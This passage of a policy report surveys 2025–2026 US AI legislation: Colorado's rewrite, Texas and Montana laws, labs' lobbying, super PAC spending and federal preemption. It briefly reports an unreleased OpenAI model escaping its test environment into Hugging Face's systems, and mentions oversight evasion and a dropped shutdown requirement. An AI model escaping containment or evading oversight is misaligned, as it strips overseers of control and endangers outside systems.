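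Elsewhere in Texas law, the Government Code's *Impact Assessments* (2026) requires impact assessments from state agencies and their vendors for "heightened scrutiny" systems. HB 149 also requires agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but it excuses a state agency from any new duty that legislators haven't funded.

### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Soon after Polis signed SB 24-205, he, its sponsor Senator Robert Rodriguez, and the attorney general promised in a letter to revise it, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Legislators couldn't agree on how, so they passed no revision in their 2025 regular session and, in a special session that August, only postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

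Polis then convened a group of business, consumer and public-sector representatives, who unanimously backed a replacement in March 2026, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026). The resulting bill, SB 26-189, appeared on 1 May and passed within two weeks, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Polis signed it on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that the law takes effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

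DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the assessments meant to detect it. Its new provisions mostly benefit consumers. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a deployer must give notice that it uses AI in a consequential decision. If the decision goes against the consumer, the deployer has 30 days to describe it and the part AI played. The consumer can then correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must tell deployers about known risks and limitations, but no longer have to explain them to the attorney general.

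Colorado's definition of a consumer expressly includes job applicants. The Texas draft listed employment among its consequential decisions but defined a consumer as someone not acting "in a commercial or employment context", so a company could have argued that applicants had no rights under it. A drafter who borrows a definition from a privacy law can unintentionally exclude a category of people in this way.

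Rodriguez's rewrite has many gaps. Most of its rules don't apply to hospitals' decisions about patients, and insurers that follow the state's existing rules on algorithms are treated as compliant. Companies get 60 days to fix a violation, though the attorney general can deny them this period for knowing or repeated violations, and the provision expires in 2030. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time position. The law is in effect for only half of that year, but the money is still very little for policing employers, lenders and landlords across a state.

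One part of the new law may be stronger than what it replaced. It states that both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and divides responsibility according to fault. It also voids contracts that would shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to the other party, so a software maker can't use its standard terms to make a small employer bear all the liability.

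The compromise drew support from groups that had been on opposite sides for two years. At the first hearing, the American Civil Liberties Union's state branch and the Colorado Technology Association testified in favour, while Consumer Reports and several labour representatives asked for amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The state's AFL-CIO, a union federation, tried unsuccessfully to remove the cure period. Its director said the bill might be "the best we can do right now" but that other states shouldn't copy it, The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* reported.

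### Montana's right to compute

Montana's Republican legislators instead limited the state's power to regulate computing. SB 212, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, created a "right to compute". The state may restrict the private use of computing tools only where the restriction is necessary, narrow and justified by a compelling interest, according to PolicyRisk's *Montana SB 212*. Legislators can override an ordinary statute with a later one, so the law probably constrains agencies and local governments more than future legislatures.

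The same act contains a safety duty for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power plant. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) provides that "the deployer shall develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and take account of guidance such as NIST's AI risk management framework.

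This duty constrains operators very little. The word "shall" makes the policy compulsory, but an operator can switch the system on first and write the policy later, with no deadline. The policy must consider the guidance but doesn't have to follow it. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts, so an operator that already has one doesn't have to do anything more.

Montana's bill was much stricter as introduced. It would have required operators to review and test their policy every year and to include a fallback for running the facility without AI. Operators in this Republican trifecta would also have needed the ability to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the removal of this shutdown requirement. Of everything legislators cut from these four states'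 bills, it had the most direct bearing on a catastrophe.

Montana's remaining clause could still help a later sponsor who proposes restoring the annual tests. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* lists ensuring that such facilities have a risk management policy as an example of a compelling government interest, so the sponsor could argue that the state has already accepted the purpose.

### Was the narrowing worth it?

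Colorado provides the best evidence that narrowing a law can preserve some of its protections. The more ambitious 2024 law protected no one because it never took effect. Its replacement is a compromise supported by business and civil rights groups, which should make another postponement less likely. Colorado's attorney general must also report each year on enforcement and on how many companies failed to cure violations, and those figures could support a stronger bill.

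Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted for the rewrite but thought it did "nowhere near enough". He has promised to introduce a bill in 2027 that would let consumers sue. Passing it may be harder now, because businesses can say they have already made a deal, and legislators who spent two years on the subject may not want to reopen it before the new law has produced results.

The downside is easier to identify in Texas, because HB 149 also overrides every city and county rule on the use of AI. The draft would have overridden only local rules on high-risk systems. So as legislators removed duties from the state law, they also stopped cities such as Austin and Houston from adding their own duties on more kinds of AI. It is unknown whether the law also makes a stronger state bill harder to pass, because the Texas legislature hasn't held a regular session since the law took effect.

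It's also unclear how much Capriglione had to give up. He withdrew most of the duties before either chamber voted on them, and the near-unanimous votes for HB 149 suggest that a somewhat stronger bill could have passed. But the governor might still have rejected it, as Virginia's governor did with a bill that was milder than Colorado's from the start. A sponsor facing a hostile governor might do better to find out which duties the governor would accept than to offer a slightly weaker version of all of them.

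If most of the duties have to go, the ones worth keeping are those that give people outside the company some evidence. A rejected tenant in Colorado will learn that software helped to reject her, which she may never find out in Texas. She can also ask what data it used, and this information may be enough to start a discrimination claim.

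## Rules that AI companies support or oppose

Technology companies opposed the first Texas draft, but a Google representative spoke in favor of Idaho's chatbot bill. When companies accept some AI rules, sponsors can present a measure as something the industry wants, instead of relying on child protection or national security. A Republican who distrusts regulation might accept a duty if the companies subject to it are asking for it. By the end of November 2026, the heads of several leading labs were asking for strict rules, but Congress had passed none of them.

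### Why a company might want a rule

The reason companies give most openly is that they want one national standard. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53, it said it would still prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations". Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June 2026 draft paired preemption of state laws with federal safety requirements and fines of up to $1 million a day for large developers that broke them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry groups were among those that objected, so companies evidently won't accept just any national standard.

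A rule can also burden a company's rivals more than the company itself. An audit or a safety team is largely a fixed cost, so it takes a much larger share of a start-up's revenue than of a large company's. OpenAI made this point when it asked Governor Newsom to spare small developers: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

Some companies want protection from lawsuits. The chatbot laws in Idaho and Nebraska shield model developers, including Google, from liability when a separate company runs the chatbot. Companies also care about public trust, because customers may hesitate to buy a product that frightens them. A lab that expects a serious accident somewhere in the industry may prefer a moderate law now to whatever legislators would pass in the weeks after it.

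A drafter can often tell a company's motives from the amendments it requests. A company that wants a single standard will ask for preemption, and one that fears lawsuits will ask for a presumption that it acted reasonably. A company that wants to burden its rivals has a reason to oppose exemptions for small firms.

### Stigler's and Yandle's theories

Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, treated regulation as a product that industries demand and politicians supply. The state can ban or require conduct and give or take money, so an industry has good reason to want that power on its side. He thought that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", though he accepted that governments sometimes force rules on an unwilling industry. A small group can win such favorable regulation because each member has a lot at stake,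 while the cost to everyone else is spread thinly.

Stigler's article argues that, "as a rule", industries acquire regulation and it is run mainly for their benefit, for example by keeping new competitors out. People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. A retrospective in ProMarket admires the article but says that Stigler overclaims, citing "as a rule" as the main example.

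Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which draws on his time as a government economist, is named after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the Baptists had moral reasons, while the bootleggers wanted their legal competitors closed for a day. The bootleggers' profits alone might not have persuaded a legislature, but the Baptists gave politicians an argument they could repeat in public.

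Yandle wrote in a 1999 follow-up, quoted in Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014), that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it. He also warned, in a passage quoted by Cafe Hayek (2025), that a carefully built regulation can reduce competition while the public believes it serves only the public interest. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later review by a regulatory economist, adds that the moral arguments that win can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. If so, the same commercial interest might need a child safety argument under one president and a security argument under another.

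The theory is harder to apply to AI because the same people often fill both roles. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for regulation on moral grounds and runs a company it would cover. Outsiders can't easily tell which role he is speaking in, and his motives could well be mixed.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's two frontier AI bills offer the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after months of fierce argument, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. Amodei later told KQED that he had had "mixed feelings" about the bill. He thought its central idea was good but its precise tests would be too rigid and would soon go out of date.

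Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, based SB 53 on advice from experts Newsom had convened after the veto. The bill mostly required what the big labs were already doing. According to a California State Senate press release, it would turn the voluntary commitments of companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law and "establish a level playing field". This appeals to a lab that already spends heavily on safety, because careless rivals can no longer save money by skipping the work. It also benefits the public, so a company's self-interest in supporting a rule doesn't by itself show that the rule is flawed.

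Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, the first major technology company to do so (Perlo, 2025, for NBC News). It's hard to say how much the endorsement achieved, because the state Senate had already passed an earlier version 37 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). It may have mattered more to Governor Newsom, who could now say that a leading lab found the duties workable. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), presented the law as a way to boost innovation as well as protect the public. But he had also chosen the experts whose advice shaped the bill, and that may have been reason enough to sign it.

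Anthropic endorsed a weakened version of SB 53. Earlier in September, legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits, which technology companies had fought before, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. The endorsement isn't evidence that Anthropic asked for the cut, and Amodei said the bill could have gone further.

### OpenAI, Meta and the New York amendments

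On SB 53, OpenAI (2025) instead asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had done both, so under this proposal it could have complied without doing anything new.

A year later OpenAI had changed its position. On 22 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 with monitoring during training and tougher cybersecurity rules, according to the blogger Alex Goryachev (2026). In July one of its unreleased models had left its testing environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. On 28 August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a bill on children and companion chatbots, and said the bill built on measures already in its products.

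OpenAI may have learned from the accident, or it may have wanted to influence a law that was likely to get stricter anyway. Either way, sponsors shouldn't treat a company's opposition as permanent.

Meta's position is less clear. Wiener lists it among the companies that had made voluntary safety commitments, and it signed the White House accord in September 2026. Meta can drop those promises at any time, so they are weak evidence that it would accept a statute.

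In New York, the argument for uniform rules helped the companies. Governor Hochul's amendments brought the RAISE Act close to California's SB 53, so a lab that already complied with the California law had little extra to do. The amendments also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. A state that copies another's law also copies the compromises made to get that law signed. But states can share rules and still add to them. Illinois added audits to what the American Enterprise Institute describes as the same core of duties.

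### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei's reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him a more capable group of misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He wanted outside evaluators working inside each lab, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with governments such as China's. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction.

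Anthropic was also circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Some of the company's usual allies were furious. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Shakeel Hashim of Transformer judged the draft weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act because it made models harder to block and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic admitted that the clause overriding state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

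On 30 November, Amodei set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The table compares them with the leaked draft, using Stanciuc's account, Bot Mutiny's summary in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), and Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
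|---|---|---|
| Risk that justifies blocking a model | Foreseeable and imminent; more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage; from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Who decides | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| What it can stop | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
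| Who checks the models | Evaluators who register with Commerce | Government agencies or organisations they license, plus evaluators inside each lab |

The November version is much stricter and deals with both of Hashim's complaints. The backlash may have caused the change, but an essay can also be more ambitious than a bill that lawyers have to defend clause by clause.

The October draft also barred every official outside that court process from suspending a model. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's two best models by letter. Anthropic had an obvious interest in preventing another shutdown like that, though many people with no stake in the company also objected to the letter.

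Amodei also asked for risk assessments whenever a lab starts training or internally deploying a frontier model, and for an industry-wide limit on how fast capabilities advance. He suggested a waiting period before a lab may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen put this period at 60 to 90 days. He rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had already adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed training its next model from November to January.

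Other companies spoke up at almost the same time. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". These statements overlap but do not set out a common bill, and the four companies would probably not agree on the text of one if a legislator asked.

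### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, adding that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September he had told the labs that if they feared superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. He also told them to stop seeking an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process to replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

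Sacks is right about fixed costs, but whether they keep competitors out depends on which companies a law covers. Amodei's principles are for frontier companies, and the California and New York laws already exempt smaller firms from their main duties. A business that adapts a small model for insurers would not have to host a team of evaluators under rules like these. Such exemptions leave a gap, though, because safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Extending a law to close that gap would strengthen Sacks's objection.

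The charge is more troubling when applied to competition among the large labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. If every lab slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His waiting period could instead shrink the leader's advantage, because it would apply first to the lab with the strongest model, and rivals could catch up while that lab waited. Whether the leader kept its advantage would depend on the exact wording of the trigger, so legislators shouldn't leave that wording to the labs.

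Sacks's alternative also has problems. A lab can slow down alone, but Amodei replied in November that a single company breaking ranks could endanger everyone, Stanton reported. Competitors who agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law, so Amodei thinks some forms of coordination would need government support. Product liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts apply it after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

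People who want much more regulation than Sacks also distrust the companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. A bill that a lab has visibly written can therefore lose supporters on the left as well as the right.

### Election spending in 2026

AI executives and investors also tried to influence who was elected to legislatures, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors, opposes most state regulation. Its rival Public First supports tighter rules and received $1 million from Amodei. Anthropic has given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that the money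 not go to elections.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from federal filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, supporting or opposing Alex Bores. His defeat in June was Leading the Future's most prominent success, although the winner had also backed the RAISE Act. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

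After that, the networks became cautious. Sledge's analysis, which ended about a week before the vote, put only 5% of their direct spending in contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The super PAC had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

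The AI groups' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which is not a neutral judge, called this a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, so many of those Republicans would probably have lost anyway.

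Some widely quoted totals for election spending combine AI with cryptocurrency. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side, and found that nine of the first twelve results went against the two industries. White (2026) later attributed $170 million of the $250 million to crypto in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The crypto industry suffered the most expensive defeat, in Ohio.

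White also explained how such groups inflate their success rates. Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future resembles, said it had backed winners in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. An AI group can likewise produce a high but uninformative success rate by giving mostly to candidates in safe seats.

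Leading the Future's money is supposed to frighten legislators who haven't yet taken a position. Doug Fiefia's easy primary win in Utah and the losses in November should make it less frightening, at least until the group spends what it has left.

### What company support buys

The cases in this table are too few and too varied for a proper test, but company opposition seems more powerful than company support.

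| Measure | Position of companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho's chatbot law | Google in favour | Law, with a shield for model developers |
| California's SB 53 | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted other commitments to count | Law, without outside audits |
| White House accord | Six companies signed | Promises with no penalties |
| Amodei's federal proposals | Several lab leaders back parts of them | No law |
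| California's SB 1047 | Much of the industry against; Anthropic had mixed feelings | Vetoed |
| Utah's HB 286 | The trade association TechNet against | Died in the House |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Nvidia against | Dropped from the defence bill |

Because a bill needs the support of the governor, chamber leaders and any group of negotiators, opponents can block it by persuading just one of them. The White House also opposed the Utah bill, so TechNet deserves little credit for its failure.

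A bill's sponsor may need support from only part of the industry. When Anthropic backed SB 53, its competitors could no longer argue convincingly that no serious lab could accept such a law. Companies tend to unite behind a measure only when it requires little of them, as the White House accord did. They also prefer to endorse bills that are mild or already likely to pass, so their support must contribute less to those bills' success than it appears to.

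Company support has done less for stricter measures in Washington. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative *National Review*, reported that Amodei's November proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described the labs' leaders as a growing political liability. Populist outlets were harsher, and *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented the labs' request for government help as a bluff.

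This suspicion is easier to find in commentary than in votes. Josh Hawley still wants mandatory federal evaluation of AI systems, and Amodei's warning won over Mike Rogers in Michigan. But a Republican sponsor who defends a bill by saying that Anthropic wants it makes it easy for opponents to allege regulatory capture. Sponsors are safer citing a lab's support as evidence that the duties are affordable. The lab shouldn't write the clauses on who pays the auditor, who can block a release and which state laws the bill overrides, because its interests are most likely to differ from the public's on those questions.

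## Keeping a state law in force against Washington

A state AI law can still fail after the governor has signed it. Congress can preempt it, a company or the Justice Department can ask a federal court to block it, federal agencies can threaten the state's grants, and the state's own officials can neglect to enforce it. The president can't cancel it by executive order, because an executive order directs federal staff. Only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation Congress has authorised can override a state statute. By December 2026 Congress had not preempted state AI laws and federal lawyers had not won a ruling against one, but Colorado had agreed to pause enforcement of its law on high-risk uses.

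### The 2025 moratorium

On 13 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium to Trump's tax and spending package, according to the *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* by Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. It would have barred states from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", a term broad enough to cover simple software that scores job applicants. Before the floor vote, the drafters limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. The House passed the package 215 to 214 on 22 May, IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported.

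The ban next faced an obstacle in Senate procedure. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a bill without the usual 60 votes. Under its rules, senators can strike a provision if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy, and a ban on state laws involves no spending. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who wanted a single national rule, told reporters he was unsure the ban could get through, according to Fortune (2025). The Senate text of 5 June therefore made the ban a condition for receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. In principle, a state could now keep its AI laws by giving up the money.

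The opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Marsha Blackburn argued that the text would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Ted Cruz then negotiated a compromise. It cut the moratorium to five years and applied it to states that wanted a share of about $500 million in federal money for AI infrastructure, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. States could still regulate child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, deceptive practices and the unauthorised use of a person's name, image or likeness, which was a priority for Blackburn.

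Under the compromise, a law in one of these categories kept its exemption only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, a test that critics called vague, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). The Institute for Law and AI warned that the test would cause lawsuits without protecting the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied that a broader exemption for generally applicable laws made their survival more likely, Reason reported. His point applies to a consumer protection law that happens to cover chatbots, but much less to a law written specifically for chatbots, whose sponsors would have had to persuade a judge that the burden was fair.

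Blackburn signalled support for the revised text on a Sunday and withdrew it late on Monday night, saying the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She didn't reject preemption in principle, but said in a statement quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* that Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy framework. She then joined Cantwell, the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July.

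The Senate's opposition to preemption was much weaker than the 99-1 vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, as Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* noted, and he acknowledged that many colleagues would "prefer not to vote on this matter". Democrats held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans to strike the provision and already had Blackburn and Collins. Once the compromise had collapsed, a senator who voted for the moratorium would probably have lost anyway and given an opponent material for a campaign ad. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the amended version had momentum until Blackburn backed out. Cruz also said that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Nobody recorded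 how many senators would have voted for the compromise. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill and had just announced his retirement, voted to keep the moratorium.

### Preemption in the defence bill

The language Quinlan found Republicans circulating in November 2025 was meant for the fiscal 2026 NDAA. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked for a place for it in the bill, and Trump publicly urged Congress to include it. In the NDAA, preemption no longer needed a budgetary purpose, so sponsors could have written an outright ban. But the NDAA needs 60 votes in the Senate, so preemption now required Democratic support.

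Negotiators left both preemption and the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. Scalise said Republicans would look for another bill to attach preemption to. Using the defence bill this way doesn't favour either side, so state officials who oppose preemption have to watch it every autumn, even though it has little to do with their laws.

### What the December 2025 order has produced

Trump signed his executive order on 11 December 2025, a week before he signed an NDAA without preemption. The order gives six tasks to different parts of the government.

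| Task | Legal force | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | A court has to agree | Federal lawyers joined a suit against Colorado; no ruling |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws, due 11 March 2026 | None by itself, but other parts of the order depend on it | Apparently unpublished |
| Bar on leftover BEAD money for states on the list | Commerce can withhold funds only as far as federal law allows | No effect on any state without the list |
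| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | A rule could preempt state law if Congress gave the FCC that power | The deadline runs from the list's publication |
| FTC statement on state laws that alter "truthful outputs", due 11 March 2026 | The agency's opinion, which doesn't bind courts | A proposal in July |
| Recommendation to Congress for a national framework | None until Congress acts | Published on 20 March |

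The lack of a published list from Commerce has held up much of the rest. The list had not appeared when Jenner & Block published *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* in the spring. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a review of federal preemption efforts dated 29 November, mentions the order, the framework and the FTC's proposal but no list. Officials may have found that naming laws would anger Republican governors, or they may have had other priorities. The delay also helps the administration somewhat, since a state that doesn't know whether its law will be on the list may hesitate to pass another.

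The broadband condition covers only "non-deployment funds", the money left once a state has paid to build its networks. Trump also told agencies to consider attaching conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state with an AI law that conflicts with the order could have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law while it receives the money. Courts may reject such conditions where Congress didn't authorise them. In November 2026 a federal judge in Rhode Island permanently barred the administration from tying public safety grants to states' help with immigration enforcement, according to Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement*. The ruling is encouraging for states, but it doesn't settle the question for AI because it involved different grants and a different policy.

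The FTC makes a more inventive argument, based on the federal ban on deceiving consumers. If a state makes a developer change a model's accurate answers to avoid unequal effects, the FTC argues, the state is requiring deception and federal law displaces its rule. On 1 July the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had already repealed the duty that best fit the FTC's theory, seven weeks before the vote.

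The exemptions in Section 8 of the order, for child safety and a few other subjects, limit only the recommendation to Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one, and under its final section nobody can enforce the order in court. *White House AI Policy Update*, by the law firm Mintz, draws a similar conclusion from the White House's opposition to Utah's HB 286.

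### The Colorado lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026 over SB 24-205, a 2024 law on high-risk uses of AI that had not yet taken effect. xAI argued that the law forced developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice, and that it violated the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and other parts of the Constitution. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, the first federal intervention against a state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported.

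The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional unequal effects by race or sex while exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity". In its complaint, the department reasoned that a company facing liability for such effects will adjust its system by demographic group, and that this adjustment is itself discrimination. The exemption is the hardest part of the law to defend. The broader argument about liability would also count against federal employment law, which has for decades restricted practices with unjustified unequal effects.

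Arguing equal protection also had a procedural advantage. Trump's order had suggested claims about interstate commerce and federal preemption, but the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an automatic right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. The judge let the federal government join the case the same day.

Weiser didn't fight for immediate enforcement. At the parties' joint request, the court ordered him on 27 April not to begin any enforcement, including investigations, until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the pause also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, which includes SB 26-189, signed by Governor Polis in May. Weiser can't act on violations that happen during the pause, even after it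 ends. Jenner & Block describe the agreement as protecting xAI, but the court's wording isn't limited to one company.

xAI doesn't have to ask for its injunction until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page says that the office must adopt them before 1 January 2027, the day SB 26-189 takes effect. If the rules come out in late December, xAI can file in late January, and the judge will then need time to read both sides' arguments. Employers and lenders will probably have a legal duty to notify people for at least two months before the state can act against anyone who ignores it.

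xAI may also have less to challenge by then. According to National Law Review, the rewrite made many of xAI's claims moot by removing the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The group Polis convened had agreed on the rewrite in March, before xAI sued, so the lawsuit did not prompt it. Trump's earlier order, which criticised the Colorado law by name, could have influenced the group. xAI can still amend its complaint, perhaps to argue that the new notices are compelled speech.

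Enforcement could be light even without the lawsuit. Weiser's office has told businesses that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked that the obligations not apply until at least twelve months after the final rules. Weiser's last term ends in January, so his successor will decide whether and how to honor the promise.

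### Three years of preemption in exchange for audits

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It offered more in return for preempting state laws than the moratorium had. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on its use or deployment. Large developers would have had to publish plans for catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would also have faced an audit every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

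Trahan's office said the state laws the draft would preempt include a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standards, although Roll Call noted that the draft itself did not distinguish that from preemption.

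On paper, the draft was better for people worried about catastrophic risk than for those worried about consumer harms. Its audits and daily fines went beyond anything in California's frontier law. But no state could have added a duty on AI development for three years, however much the models changed. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft turned the current floor on state law into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for addressing loss of control but opposed the preemption.

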